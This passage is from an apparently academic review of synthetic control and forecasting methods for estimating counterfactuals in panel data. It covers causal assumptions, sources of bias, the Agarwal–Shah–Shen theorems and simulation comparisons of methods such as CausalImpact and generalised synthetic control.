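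Every method so far needs the controls' outcomes in the evaluation period. Deb, Dwivedi and Basu (2025), in *Counterfactual Forecasting for Panel Data*, want forecasts for dates that nobody has observed yet. Their method, FOCUS, assumes that the factors follow an autoregression, $\lambda_t=A\lambda_{t-1}+\eta_t$, and has two steps:

1. Estimate the factors and loadings by principal components from a table with gaps. For each pair of periods, the method computes the covariance from the units observed in both.
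2. Estimate $A$ by regressing each period's factors on the previous period's, and forecast $h$ periods past the last date $T$ as $\hat\mu_i'\hat A^h\hat\lambda_T$.

The error of this forecast, relative to the best forecast from the past factors, shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of units or periods, whichever is smaller. Deb and colleagues report that in simulations with autoregressive factors, FOCUS was more accurate than two existing methods, one based on singular spectrum analysis and one on neural networks. They also tested it on HeartSteps, a study that sent people up to five prompts a day to walk. High step counts after one prompt tended to be followed by low counts after the next, and FOCUS used this pattern to forecast later step counts better than singular spectrum analysis did.

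Where control data exist, however, forecasting the factors is a poor substitute for observing them. If a factor has an autoregressive coefficient of 0.8, its past values leave 36% of its variance unexplained one week ahead, 83% four weeks ahead and over 99% sixteen weeks ahead, when the forecast is close to the long-run average. FOCUS is therefore better suited to planning an intervention than to evaluating a past one.

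### Dividing the work between controls and a trend

Many economic series wander without returning to a fixed level. Two unrelated series of this kind often appear to move together for decades, so weights fitted to such series can match the past closely but forecast poorly. Principal components have the same weakness. Alexei Onatski and Chen Wang showed in 2021 that the first three components of a large set of independent random walks explain more than 80% of the variance, even though the series have no common factors.

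A common remedy is to match period-to-period changes instead of levels. This removes accidental matches between trends, but if the units really do share a trend, it also discards the best evidence about the weights. Liu and Xu (2026), in *The Harmonic Synthetic Control Method*, let the data choose a compromise. They split the treated series into a weighted average of controls and a smooth path $E_t$ of its own:

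$$\min_{w,E}\;\frac1\rho\sum_t\Big(y_t-\sum_jw_jx_{jt}-E_t\Big)^2+\frac{1}{1-\rho}\sum_t(E_{t+1}-E_t)^2+\text{a ridge penalty on }w.$$

The weights are non-negative and sum to one. The forecast adds the controls' weighted average in the evaluation period to an extrapolation of $E_t$. When $\rho$ is 1, $E_t$ is constant and the method is a synthetic control with an intercept. When $\rho$ is 0, $E_t$ accounts for the entire gap and the weights depend only on changes. When $\rho$ is between 0 and 1, slow movements count for less than fast ones in fitting the weights. With 80 training periods, the fastest fluctuations count about 35 times as much as the slowest at $\rho=0.95$, and about 2,600 times as much at $\rho=0$. Liu and Xu choose $\rho$ by repeatedly shortening the training period and forecasting the outcomes they held out.

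They illustrate this with two simulated data sets, each with 10 controls and 20 evaluation periods. In one, the units share a single wandering trend. In the other, each unit has a wandering trend of its own as well. The root mean squared errors after the intervention date were:

| Method | Shared trend only | Shared and individual trends |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic control on levels, with intercept | 2.2 | 15.3 |
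| Synthetic control on changes | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Harmonic, $E_t$ held at its last value | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Harmonic, smoother $E_t$ with an autoregressive forecast | 2.7 | 3.4 |

The harmonic method was slightly less accurate when the trend was shared, but it avoided a large error when the trend was not shared. Liu and Xu report the same pattern in a larger set of simulations. They also argue that ridge augmentation cannot fully correct a false match, because it starts from weights that the match has already distorted.

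Using Hong Kong's GDP per person around its 1997 return to China, Liu and Xu found that an intermediate $\rho$ forecast best and that the harmonic method had the smallest rolling forecast errors of the methods they compared. That comparison probably favors the harmonic method, since it tunes $\rho$ on the same kind of forecast. Another familiar problem is that, in the simulated examples, they chose $\rho$ by accuracy one period ahead but then forecast 20 periods.

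### When each method should beat leading components

| Method | Main assumption about the controls | When it should beat leading components |
|---|---|---|
| Spike-and-slab regression (CausalImpact) | A few controls contain most of the useful information | Some controls closely resemble the treated unit and the rest are mostly noise |
| Ridge-augmented synthetic control | An average of controls nearly matches the treated unit | The treated unit lies just outside the range of a small set of comparable controls |
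| Bayesian donor selection | The treated unit is a weighted average of some controls, exactly or nearly | Many controls are irrelevant and few movements are common to all |
| Generalised synthetic control | Loadings are constant and covariates have stable effects | Measured covariates explain much of the variation |
| Its Bayesian version | Treated and control units share factors that evolve smoothly | The treated units' own history helps to identify factors that are minor among the controls |
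| Instrumented components | Measured characteristics determine the loadings | Training is short, or units change their characteristics over time |
| FarmTreat | A few links between units remain after removing the factors | Training is long and some controls share local shocks with the treated unit |
| Compositional model | Correlations between departures from trend are stable or change slowly | There are only a few controls, all closely related to the treated units |
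| Graphical model | Each series depends directly on a few others | Treated units need different predictors, or many units may have felt the intervention |
| FOCUS | The factors follow a stable autoregression | The controls' outcomes are not yet available |
| Harmonic synthetic control | The treated unit is an average of controls plus a smooth path of its own | The treated unit has a persistent trend that the controls lack |

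## What theory requires and what it proves

A forecast that tracked the treated unit closely throughout training is a credible counterfactual only if the intervention alone explains why the unit later departed from it. Tierney and colleagues divide this requirement into three conditions. Without the intervention:

1. the relationship between the treated units and the control series would have stayed the same;
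2. the control series would have taken the same values, so there were no spillovers;
3. the treated units' outcomes during training would have been the same, so nobody acted in anticipation.

Each condition compares what happened with something that did not happen, so a good fit in the training period can't prove any of them.

### How each violation biases the estimate

The first condition fails if a rival supermarket opens beside the treated stores in the week of the change. Sales there would have fallen anyway, so the forecast is too high and the estimated effect is too low. If a rival closes instead, the estimated effect is too high. Control series correct for events that affect treated and control stores in the usual proportions, but not for local events like these.

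The way a company picks its stores can also break the first condition. *Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Pre-Treatment Fit* (Ferman and Pinto, 2019) allows the choice of treated units to depend on the shared factors and the loadings, but not on the noise specific to each unit. So a company may choose stores in growing towns, as long as the forecast accounts for the growth. But if it chooses stores because they have just had a few unlucky weeks, their sales will recover even without the intervention, and the estimated effect will be too high.

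Spillovers violate the second condition. If the intervention changes control $j$ by $s_j$ in some period, the forecast changes by $\sum_jw_js_j$, so the error in the estimated effect is

$$-\sum_jw_js_j.$$

If the new layout attracts shoppers from the control stores, the analyst counts those sales twice, because the treated stores gain them and the forecast falls when the controls lose them. With the weights (0.5, 0.5, 1) from the earlier example, a loss of 1 at every control adds 2 to the estimated effect. With a synthetic control, it would add only 1, because the weights sum to one. If the change also helps the control stores, perhaps because their managers copy it, the estimate is too low. A spillover that reaches only controls with negative weights biases the estimate in the opposite direction.

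Anticipation can bias the estimate in either direction. If smokers stock up before a tax rise, sales in the training period are too high, which raises the forecast and exaggerates the effect. Sales then fall while smokers use up their stocks, which exaggerates it further. But if smokers start quitting as soon as the legislature announces the tax, the forecast is too low and the estimate misses part of the effect.

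A model that adapts quickly is more vulnerable to anticipation because it gives recent weeks more weight. In a model with only a constant and 52 weeks of training, the last four weeks have 8% of the total weight if the discount factor is 1, but 20% if it is 0.95. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini, 2026) recommends ending the training period on the last date before anyone could have responded.

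### When the weights cancel the shared factors

The factor model shows what the weights must achieve for the forecast to be right on average. Leaving out constants, suppose that

$$Y_{1t}(0)=\mu_1'\lambda_t+\varepsilon_{1t},\qquad x_{jt}=\mu_j'\lambda_t+\varepsilon_{jt}.$$

The error in the estimated effect is the true counterfactual minus the forecast:

$$Y_{1t}(0)-\sum_jw_jx_{jt}=\Big(\mu_1-\sum_jw_j\mu_j\Big)'\lambda_t+\varepsilon_{1t}-\sum_jw_j\varepsilon_{jt}.$$

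If the weighted loadings of the controls equal the treated unit's loadings, the term in brackets is zero. The factors then cancel, however they change after the intervention, and only noise with mean zero remains. The controls need not resemble the treated unit in any other way.

Analysts can't directly check the assumption of matching loadings because they don't observe the loadings. Park and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2025), in *Single proxy synthetic control*, contrast it with the assumption behind the original synthetic control, that a weighted average of controls matches the treated unit exactly in every training period. Analysts can see whether that match exists.

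Suppose the treated store also responds to tourism, with a loading of 2, and no control store does. No set of weights can cancel this factor. If average tourism is the same in both periods, it only adds noise to the forecast. If its average rises by 1.5, the estimated effect is too high by 3 every week. Over 16 weeks this adds up to 48. By comparison, if the weekly errors were independent with a standard deviation of 3, their total would have a standard deviation of only 12.

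If such a missing factor affects several treated units, their errors in training are correlated, and Tierney and colleagues' model widens the interval for the total as a result. This does not correct the forecast, and the interval may still be too narrow if the factor shifts for the whole evaluation period instead of fluctuating as it did before.

Leaving out a component has a similar effect even if the controls contain all the factors. If $b_i$ is the treated unit's true coefficient on component $i$, keeping the first $h$ of $r$ components leaves an error of

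$$\sum_{i=h+1}^{r}b_if_{it}.$$

If the treated unit has a coefficient of 0.8 on an omitted fifth component, the forecast is too low by 2.4 whenever that component is 3 above its training mean. Unlike a factor that the controls lack, this movement is in the data, so including the fifth component removes the error, though it means estimating more coefficients. Agarwal and colleagues (2020) describe this kind of error as unavoidable when many small movements exist and the analyst keeps only the largest. In their analysis, its size depends on $\sqrt{\sum_{i>h}b_i^2}$, so it is zero only if the treated unit's coefficients on the omitted components are all zero.

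One might doubt that outcomes follow a linear factor model at all. Abadie, Agarwal and Shah (2023), in *A Causal Inference Framework for Data Rich Environments*, show that a linear factor model is a good approximation if each unit's expected outcome is a smooth function of a few hidden characteristics, even a highly nonlinear one. With $q$ characteristics and smoothness $S$ (roughly, how many times the function can be differentiated), they can approximate the outcomes by $r$ factors with

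$$\text{error}\le C\delta^{S},\qquad r\le C'\delta^{-q},$$

for any positive $\delta$ and some constants $C$ and $C'$. With $S=2$, reducing $\delta$ from 1 to 0.1 makes the error bound 100 times smaller. The limit on the number of factors becomes 10 times larger if there is one hidden characteristic, but 10,000 times larger if there are four. They also prove that principal component regression gives consistent estimates of average effects under this approximate model as the numbers of units and measurements grow. This makes a factor model plausible in many settings, but not necessarily one with only two or three factors.

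### Why a longer training period may not remove the bias

Even if some weights cancel the factors exactly, fitting the controls to the treated series may not find them. Ferman and Pinto study a synthetic control with a fixed number of controls and a training period that grows without limit. If every unit has noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and $\Omega$ is the average of $\lambda_t\lambda_t'$ during training, the weights end up minimising

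$$\Big(\mu_1-\sum_jw_j\mu_j\Big)'\Omega\Big(\mu_1-\sum_jw_j\mu_j\Big)+\sigma^2\Big(1+\sum_jw_j^2\Big).$$

The first term is smallest when the loadings match. The second is smallest when the weights are spread evenly, because averaging over controls reduces noise. The minimum is a compromise between the two, so the loadings generally don't match.

For example, suppose there is one factor with variance 1, and the treated unit has a loading of 1. Control A also has a loading of 1 and control B has a loading of 0, so the right weights are 1 on A and 0 on B. If the noise variance is 1, the criterion instead gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3. When the factor rises by 6 after the intervention, the forecast rises by only 4, and the estimated effect is too high by 2. More years of training do not reduce this error, but less noise does. With a noise variance of 0.1, the weight on A is 0.92 and the error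 is 0.5.

Ferman and Pinto note that there is no bias if the treatment is unrelated to the factors. In this example, that would mean the factor is expected to be no higher after the intervention than in training. But analysts use control series because they fear that something else may have shifted at the same time as the intervention.

This result seems to contradict the 2010 study of California, which proved that a bound on the bias shrinks as training lengthens, but that proof assumes a perfect match in the training period. *Why Synthetic Control estimators are biased and what to do about it* (2021) explains that weights with the wrong loadings can match the treated unit closely only if the noise happens to make up the difference in period after period. This becomes less likely with longer training, smaller noise, or fewer controls to choose from. A close match over a long period is therefore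 good evidence that the weights have the right loadings, but lengthening the period doesn't make a loose match good evidence.

One partial remedy is to subtract each unit's training mean before choosing the weights, so the weights don't have to reproduce a constant gap between units. Ferman and Pinto show that, under some conditions, this version has less bias and variance than difference-in-differences. *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026) also describes estimators that weight the training periods as well as the units, which reduces the bias from factors that change over time.

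Park and Tchetgen Tchetgen instead reverse the regression. They treat the controls as noisy measurements of the treated unit's $Y(0)$ and look for a combination whose average, given $Y(0)$, equals $Y(0)$. Suppose one control and the treated unit both have a loading of 1 on a factor with variance 1, and only the control has noise, also with variance 1. Least squares gives a coefficient of 0.5, while their condition gives the correct value of 1. If only the treated unit has this noise, least squares gives the correct value of 1, while their condition, applied to training data, gives 2. Their method therefore suits cases where most of the noise is in the controls.

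Principal components reduce the bias by averaging over many controls. In the earlier calculation with 43 controls that all followed one factor, noise shrank the coefficient by only 1/44. But averaging helps only with movements that many controls share. If a movement appears in only two or three stores, adding 40 unrelated stores does not reduce the noise, and the problem that Ferman and Pinto describe remains.

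### When the controls move in a new pattern

Averaging over many controls also does not help if the controls start to move in a new way after the intervention. In the earlier example, the three controls always moved in the ratio 1:1:2, and the treated unit moved three times as far as the factor. Suppose the factor is 2 in the evaluation period, so the treated unit's counterfactual is 6 and the controls would normally be (2, 2, 4). A new factor, which does not affect the treated unit, adds 3 to the third control, so the analyst sees (2, 2, 7).

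| Weights that fit the training data exactly | Forecast from (2, 2, 4) | Forecast from (2, 2, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 1), from principal component regression | 6 | 9 |
| (1, 1, 0.5) | 6 | 7.5 |
| (0, 0, 1.5) | 6 | 10.5 |
| (3, 0, 0) | 6 | 6 |

Principal component regression forecasts 9 instead of 6, so the estimated effect is too low by 3. To see where the 9 comes from, split the new values into a part that follows the old pattern and a remainder:

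$$(2,2,7)=3\times(1,1,2)+(-1,-1,1).$$

The component has the value it would have had if the factor had risen to 3, so the forecast is three times 3, or 9. This is 50% too high, even though the remainder accounts for only 5% of the sum of squares.

The weights (3, 0, 0) give the right answer only because they ignore the control that the new factor affected. If the new factor had also raised the treated unit by 3, as it did the third control, the true counterfactual would have been 9 and the weights would have given the wrong answer. The new factor never moved during training, so the training data contain no information about which case applies.

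Subspace inclusion rules out such patterns. It requires that, leaving noise aside, every row of the evaluation-period control table be a weighted sum of rows from the training table. In this example the training rows are all multiples of (1, 1, 2), so (20, 20, 40) satisfies the condition and (2, 2, 7) does not. Because the condition restricts only the pattern of the controls, it allows a boom or slump far outside past experience, provided that the shared movements affect the controls in the same proportions as before and the relationship to the treated unit remains linear. The analyst can test for new patterns because the controls are still observed after the intervention.

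A training period in which a factor did not vary is risky for the same reason. If a year of sales includes no fuel shortage, an analyst cannot learn from it how much each store depends on customers who drive, so a shortage during the evaluation period creates a new pattern even if the stores have not changed. Subspace inclusion is more plausible when the training period includes varied conditions.

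Subspace inclusion concerns only the controls, so it does not guarantee the first causal condition. If the treated unit's loading rises from 3 to 4 for reasons unrelated to the intervention, the controls are still (2, 2, 4) and the forecast is still 6, but the true counterfactual is 8.

### What Agarwal, Shah and Shen prove

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under subspace inclusion and some further assumptions, principal component regression finds usable weights and forecasts the counterfactual accurately in large samples. Let $X$ be the noiseless training table of $p$ controls over $n$ periods, and let $r$ be its rank, the number of independent patterns in it. The analyst sees this table with added noise and possibly missing entries. The treated unit's expected outcome is a weighted sum of the columns of $X$, with weights that do not change after the intervention.

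Many sets of weights can give the same expected outcome. The theorem's target is $w^*$, the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is (0.5, 0.5, 1) in the example. If subspace inclusion holds, all of these sets give the same forecast, so finding $w^*$ is enough. But the weights do not show which controls resemble the treated unit. If the treated unit really were three times the first control, the method would still give (0.5, 0.5, 1).

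How well the method recovers $w^*$ depends on a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{snr}=\frac{\rho\,s_r}{\sqrt n+\sqrt p},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the table's entries that the analyst observes and $s_r$ is the size of the weakest pattern in $X$. The denominator is roughly the size of the largest pattern that pure noise would create. When the analyst keeps exactly $r$ components and the ratio is large enough, then with high probability

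$$\|\hat w-w^*\|^2\le C\log(np)\left(\frac{r\|w^*\|^2}{\text{snr}^2}+\frac{\|w^*\|_1^2}{\text{snr}^4}\right),$$

where $\|w^*\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared weights, $\|w^*\|_1$ is the sum of their absolute values, and $C$ depends on the noise. The error therefore vanishes if the ratio grows fast enough. A companion theorem shows that if the ratio stays bounded, and $n$ grows no faster than $p$, no method of any kind can guarantee that the error will vanish.

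For a table the size of the supermarket study's (52 weeks and 43 controls), with noise of standard deviation 1 in each store, the denominator is 13.8. A factor of variance 1 that moves all stores equally has size $\sqrt{52\times43}=47.3$, for a ratio of 3.4. Doubling both the weeks and the stores would raise the ratio to 4.9. A lake factor with the same variance that moves only three stores has size 12.5 and a ratio of 0.9, so it is hard to distinguish from noise. Its ratio never exceeds 1.7, however long training lasts. Because the formula uses the weakest pattern, one such factor removes the guarantee for the whole set of weights.

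The forecasting theorem bounds the average squared difference between the forecast and the expected counterfactual over the evaluation period. Suppose the shared movements are of similar strength, their number is fixed, $\|w^*\|_1$ stays bounded, and $n$, $p$ and the number of evaluation periods grow in proportion. Then the expected squared error shrinks roughly like $1/n$, apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier rate was $1/\sqrt n$. Halving the typical forecast error requires four times as many periods and controls under the new rate, compared with sixteen times as many under the old one. The earlier work assumed that all periods come from the same distribution. The new theorem replaces this assumption with subspace inclusion, which suits policy evaluation better because conditions often change. A second bound holds with high probability for a single data set, but it has a term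 that shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$.

The theory assumes that the analyst knows $r$, which is a serious limitation. Agarwal and colleagues leave the case where the analyst uses the wrong number of components to future work. Their theorems also don't cover averaging over several numbers of components, or coefficients that drift, so they apply only to a simplified form of Tierney and colleagues' procedure. The constants in the bounds are unknown, so an analyst can't use the theorems to calculate how accurate a forecast from 52 weeks of data will be.

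The theorems also require noise that is independent from one period to the next. *Robust Synthetic Control*, which uses the same technique, makes this assumption too, and Ferman and Pinto object that it is often implausible in applications. A control store with a new manager may sell less than expected for months, and in a short table such deviations can look like shared movements. Ferman and Pinto know of no estimator that avoids the bias with a fixed number of controls unless it makes an extra assumption of this kind. The factor literature offers methods that tolerate more dependence when there are many controls and many training periods.

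### Series that wander

The assumptions about noise fail most badly when each unit has a random trend of its own. Liu and Xu separate such trends from the shared factors and from short-lived noise:

$$Y_{it}(0)=\mu_i'\lambda_t+R_{it}+\varepsilon_{it}.$$

The term $R_{it}$ might be a random walk, which adds a new random step each period. Unlike ordinary noise, chance resemblances between independent random walks do not average out over a long training period, so the fitted weights can differ greatly from the ones that match the shared factors.

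Regressing the treated unit on unrelated nonstationary controls often gives statistically significant coefficients. *A Synthetic Business Cycle Approach to Counterfactual Analysis with Nonstationary Macroeconomic Data* (2025) calls this the spurious synthetic control problem, and requiring non-negative weights that sum to one does not solve it. The paper adds that researchers often do not check whether the part of each series that the factors do not explain is stable over time.

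Even if the weights cancel the shared factors, the individual trends leave a gap of $R_{1t}-\sum_jw_jR_{jt}$, which also wanders. Suppose the gap changes each week by a random step with a standard deviation of 1. After 16 weeks, the gap has a standard deviation of 4, and the error in the estimated average effect over those weeks has a standard deviation of 2.4. If the weekly errors were instead independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, the error in the average would have a standard deviation of 0.25. With the wandering gap, extending the evaluation to a year would raise the error's standard deviation from 2.4 to 4.2.

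A trustworthy forecast of wandering series requires cointegration, which means that some weighted combination of the treated and control series stays within a stable range even though each series wanders. Liu and Xu cite Ricardo Masini and Marcelo Medeiros, who showed that without cointegration the estimated effects diverge and tests detect nonexistent effects far too often. Individual random walks also violate the assumptions behind the theoretical results of Ferman and Pinto, Arkhangelsky and colleagues, and Agarwal and colleagues.

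A shared random trend, by contrast, makes the right weights easier to find. In the example with controls A and B, the weight on A was 2/3 when the factor and the noise both had variance 1. If the factor's variance in training is 100, the weight rises to 0.99, because even a small mismatch in the loadings creates a large error. Ferman and Pinto prove that shared factors that grow without limit cause no bias in long samples for a synthetic control with the means removed, if some weights can match the loadings on those factors, though stable factors can still cause bias.

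The analyst therefore needs to know whether the control series share the treated unit's trend. If they do not, a dynamic model with a drifting constant gives some protection, because the constant can follow a changing gap between the treated unit and the controls during training, and the forecast interval widens with each week after the intervention. Setting the discount factor to 1 removes this protection.

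### When the intervention affects the controls

Some interventions affect almost every unit. A new metro line, for example, can change rents throughout a city, leaving no unaffected district to use as a control. An analyst can then return to forecasting from the treated units' own past. Recent work gives this approach more support than the conflicting forecasts for California would suggest.

In *Forecasted Treatment Effects*, Botosaru, Giacomini and Weidner (2024) consider a policy that affects many units at once. They forecast each unit from its own history and average the gaps between the actual and forecast outcomes. Individual forecasts can be poor, as long as their errors average zero across units. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10, their average has a standard deviation of 2.5 for 16 units and 0.7 for 200.

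A simple regression of each unit's past outcomes on time gives unbiased forecasts for a wide class of series, including random walks, even with only a few periods of data and without a correct model of the random part. But if the series have a systematic trend, the fitted curve must be at least as flexible as that trend. For example, a straight line fitted to an accelerating decline gives forecasts that are too high.

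The approach fails if an unforeseeable shock hits all treated units after the intervention. A recession that lowers every outcome by 3 creates an error of 3 in the average, whether there are 16 units or 200. Botosaru and colleagues suggest a placebo test with an earlier, invented intervention date, but this can't detect a shock that comes after the real intervention. Their remedy for a common shock is to use a control group or another outcome that is affected by the shock but not by the policy, which is in effect a control series.

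Celli and colleagues compare the two approaches in simulations on a map of 3,109 US counties. In each run they treat 200 random counties, with five periods before the intervention and one after. Treatment raises a county's outcome by 5, and each treated neighbour adds 1.2, so the true average effect on treated counties, including spillovers, is 5.45. The control-based method is a form of difference-in-differences that adjusts for county characteristics and uses only counties the researcher believes to be unaffected. The others forecast from the past, either with a random forest (a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees) or with the linear trends of Botosaru and colleagues. The table gives the bias, with the standard deviation of the estimates in brackets:

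| Who the researcher believes is affected | Control-based method | Random forest | Linear trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The counties that really are | 0.01 (0.11) | 0.09 (0.57) | 0.07 (0.65) |
| Counties within 60 km of a treated one | −0.11 (0.12) | 0.09 (0.57) | 0.07 (0.65) |
| Counties within 30 km of a treated one | −0.41 (0.12) | 0.09 (0.57) | 0.07 (0.65) |
| Nobody is unaffected (wider spillovers, true effect 5.93) | not available | 0.09 (0.57) | 0.07 (0.66) |

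The 30 km rule misses 826 of the 928 untreated counties that received spillovers, and these contaminate the control group. The resulting comparison is much more biased than the forecasts. It still has a lower root mean squared error, which combines bias and variability, at 0.42 against 0.57 and 0.65 for the forecasts. But it can give false confidence, because an interval of about two standard deviations on either side of the estimate would contain the true effect in only about 7% of cases.

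Shocks common to all counties probably explain most of the forecasts' variability. The standard deviation of the random forest's estimate of the average effect was 0.57 for the 200 treated counties and 0.55 for all 3,109, so averaging over more counties barely reduced it. Observing a control group lets the analyst remove errors caused by such shocks.

These results suggest a rough rule that the controls are worth keeping when spillovers would bias the control-based estimate by less than the standard deviation of unforeseeable common shocks. For California, the two forecasts from the state's own past disagreed so widely that only very large spillovers would justify giving up the control states. Forecasting from the past may be better when a policy reshapes a whole city within a few months and common shocks are small during that time.

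The choice is less clear in Celli and colleagues' real example, which estimates how much police protection reduced car theft. After a terrorist attack on a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in July 1994, the government posted police outside Jewish and Muslim institutions. This protected 37 blocks, but thieves may have moved a few streets away. Monthly thefts per protected block changed by −0.035 in August and −0.055 in September compared with blocks more than two blocks away, and by +0.050 and −0.008 compared with blocks one block away. A forecast from each block's own past gave −0.049 and −0.046. This broadly agrees with the comparison to distant blocks, which supports the view that the nearest blocks were poor controls. However, the August estimates that use controls are too imprecise to prove it.

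Principal components offer some protection against local spillovers because they spread the weight over many controls. If 43 controls have equal weights that sum to one and three neighbouring stores each lose 10, the forecast falls by 0.7. If those three stores had half the weight, perhaps because they resemble the treated store most, the forecast would fall by 5. Spreading the weight does not reduce the effect of spillovers that reach all controls. In either case, the estimate combines each treated unit's own response with any spillovers it received from other treated units, so it may not predict what happens if the company extends the change to every store. Sales taken from the chain's other stores would then no longer count as a gain.

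### When the intervention changes how a series behaves

Schaffe-Odeleye, Takanashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic causal inference with time series data*, argue that difference-in-differences, synthetic controls and interrupted time series can all give biased estimates when an intervention changes a series' volatility or how long shocks last, as well as its level. The bias arises, they argue, because the methods do not separate the effect of the intervention from the series' ordinary dynamics.

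Much of this objection can be answered for a counterfactual forecast, because the analyst doesn't need to model how the intervention changes the series' dynamics. The forecast has to describe how the series would have behaved without the intervention, and the actual outcomes already show how it behaved with it. Suppose a series normally averages 10, and half of any deviation carries over to the next week. The intervention raises the series by 4 in the first week and increases the carry-over to 90%. Ignoring noise, the actual outcomes are 14, 13.6 and 13.24, the counterfactual is 10 throughout, and the gaps of 4, 3.6 and 3.24 are the true effects.

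The objection does apply if the forecast uses the treated unit's outcomes from after the intervention. In the second week, a model that starts from the previous week's actual value of 14 forecasts $10+0.5\times4=12$, and the apparent effect falls from 3.6 to 1.6. Tierney and colleagues avoid this by freezing the model at the intervention.

Schaffe-Odeleye and colleagues distinguish this forecast from the retrospective analysis they prefer, which fits one model to the whole series, including the period after the intervention. Their model represents the effect as a combination of an immediate jump, a lasting change in level and a change in trend. They estimate the difference between the expected paths with and without the intervention, so they treat noise in the actual outcomes as error.

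In their simulations with one treated series, 100 controls and 72 periods, the squared error of a synthetic control was almost three times that of their model. Its nominal 95% intervals had 85% coverage, compared with 94% for their model. But the simulated series share no factors, so the controls contain no information about the treated unit's movements beyond its average path. Much of the synthetic control's disadvantage also comes from noise in the observed series, which their model smooths out. The simulations therefore show the benefit of smoothing when controls are uninformative, but provide little evidence about cases where controls track the treated unit well.

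Using the later data makes the estimate more precise if the assumed form of the effect is right. If it is wrong, the model may attribute part of the effect to the baseline. Forecasting $Y(0)$ requires no assumption about the form of the effect, which is a considerable advantage when nobody knows whether a change will fade, persist or grow.

Their application to the British lockdown of March 2020 also shows that modelling dynamics does not replace control series. Using monthly unemployment from 2015 to 2021 and no controls, they estimate that the lockdown raised unemployment sharply and that recovery took nearly a year. But the pandemic would have disrupted the economy even without a lockdown, and a model of the national series alone cannot separate the lockdown's effect from the pandemic's.

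## Simulations in which the true counterfactual is known

In a simulation, the researcher generates the treated units' outcomes with and without the intervention. Each method forecasts the outcomes without the intervention, which it isn't given, and the researcher compares the forecasts with the true values. This measures the error directly, which is impossible with a real intervention. The results show how a method performs under the conditions the researcher chose, but not whether a particular chain of stores meets those conditions.

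### Twenty treated stores and two wandering factors

Tierney and colleagues generated data sets with 40 control series, 20 treated series, 52 training periods and 22 evaluation periods. Without the intervention, every series follows a factor model with two random-walk factors:

$$Y_{it}(0)=\mu_i'\lambda_t+\varepsilon_{it},\qquad \lambda_t=\lambda_{t-1}+\omega_t,\qquad \omega_t\sim N(0,\,0.8I).$$

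Each store's two loadings come from a uniform distribution between 0.1 and 0.4. The noise is correlated between stores, and its overall size changes slowly over time. From the intervention onwards, the treated stores follow a separate copy of the factors. This copy starts from the factors' last values before the intervention, takes its own random steps and drifts upwards by 0.1 per period.

The drift alone raises the average outcome of the treated stores by 1.1 by the last period. The separate random steps give the true effect in that period a standard deviation of about 2.1, so it is negative in roughly 30% of data sets. This variation does not make the methods less accurate, because they all use the actual outcomes and their errors come only from forecasting $Y(0)$.

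The study compared four methods: the dynamic model averaged over one to five principal components, CausalImpact, difference-in-differences, and generalised synthetic control with up to five factors. Their point estimates of the average effect had similar errors, although the largest errors from difference-in-differences were larger than those from the other methods. This similarity is unsurprising because the simulated loadings are all positive and fairly close together, so the sum of the two factors accounts for about 95% of the shared variation and their difference for only 5%. A method that tracks one common movement can therefore capture most of the shared variation.

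The intervals differed much more. For each data set, Tierney and colleagues calculated the share of the 22 periods in which the 95% interval contained the true average effect. The table gives percentiles of that share across data sets. The last row, added for comparison, shows the percentiles that exact 95% intervals would give if errors were independent across periods.

| Method | 2.5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 97.5% |
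|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic model with components | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CausalImpact | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Difference-in-differences | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Generalised synthetic control | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exact intervals, independent errors | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

CausalImpact's intervals are too narrow. It forecasts each treated store separately, so computing an interval for their average requires assuming that the stores' errors are independent. With 20 stores, a correlation of only 0.05 between the errors would reduce the coverage of a nominal 95% interval to 84%.

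The correlation probably comes from the factors. In the published design, the noise correlations between stores are as likely to be negative as positive, so they largely cancel in an average. But a forecast that responds too weakly to a shared factor is wrong in the same direction at every treated store, because all the loadings are positive.

The evidence that generalised synthetic control understates uncertainty is weaker than Tierney and colleagues suggest. The method's row matches that of the exact intervals except in the lowest percentile. Forecast errors that persist from one period to the next would lower that percentile even for a perfectly calibrated method, because the misses would cluster in a few data sets. The results for individual stores are stronger evidence against generalised synthetic control, because both it and CausalImpact had coverage below 90% in about a quarter of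 data sets.

The dynamic model's intervals are somewhat too wide, which is a safer error than being too narrow. Tierney and colleagues attribute part of the excess width to the model's allowance for variation in the treated series that the control series cannot explain. Discounting the error covariances may also widen the intervals, as may letting the coefficients drift, which is unnecessary here because the loadings are constant.

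The difference-in-differences intervals covered the true average in every period of nearly every data set because they were extremely wide, so high coverage alone is not a reason to prefer the method. For single stores, its intervals covered the true value less than half the time.

The number of data sets is uncertain. The paper reports 1,000 replications, but its supplement reports 25, which fits the table better. Coverage over 22 periods must be a multiple of 1/22. Neither 0.52 nor 0.79 is, so these figures were presumably interpolated between data sets. With 1,000 data sets, the usual interpolation would land almost exactly on a multiple. If there were only 25, the lowest percentile depends on the two worst data sets, so the gap between 0.79 and 0.91 in the first column would not be solid evidence. CausalImpact's median of 0.86 would still be fairly solid.

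The design also favours models whose assumptions match the simulated data. Each store has constant loadings on shared factors, as generalised synthetic control assumes, and the noise is correlated and changes in size, which the dynamic model allows for. The data violate the parallel trends assumption of difference-in-differences. The intervention does not spill over to the controls, and nobody anticipates it. The comparison therefore supports the conclusion that, when the causal assumptions hold and treated units have errors in common, modelling the units together gives safer intervals for their average than modelling them one at a time.

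### Three tests of principal component regression

Agarwal and colleagues used simulations in their 2020 paper to illustrate their theorems, without comparing principal component regression to other methods. All the noise was independent, as the theorems require.

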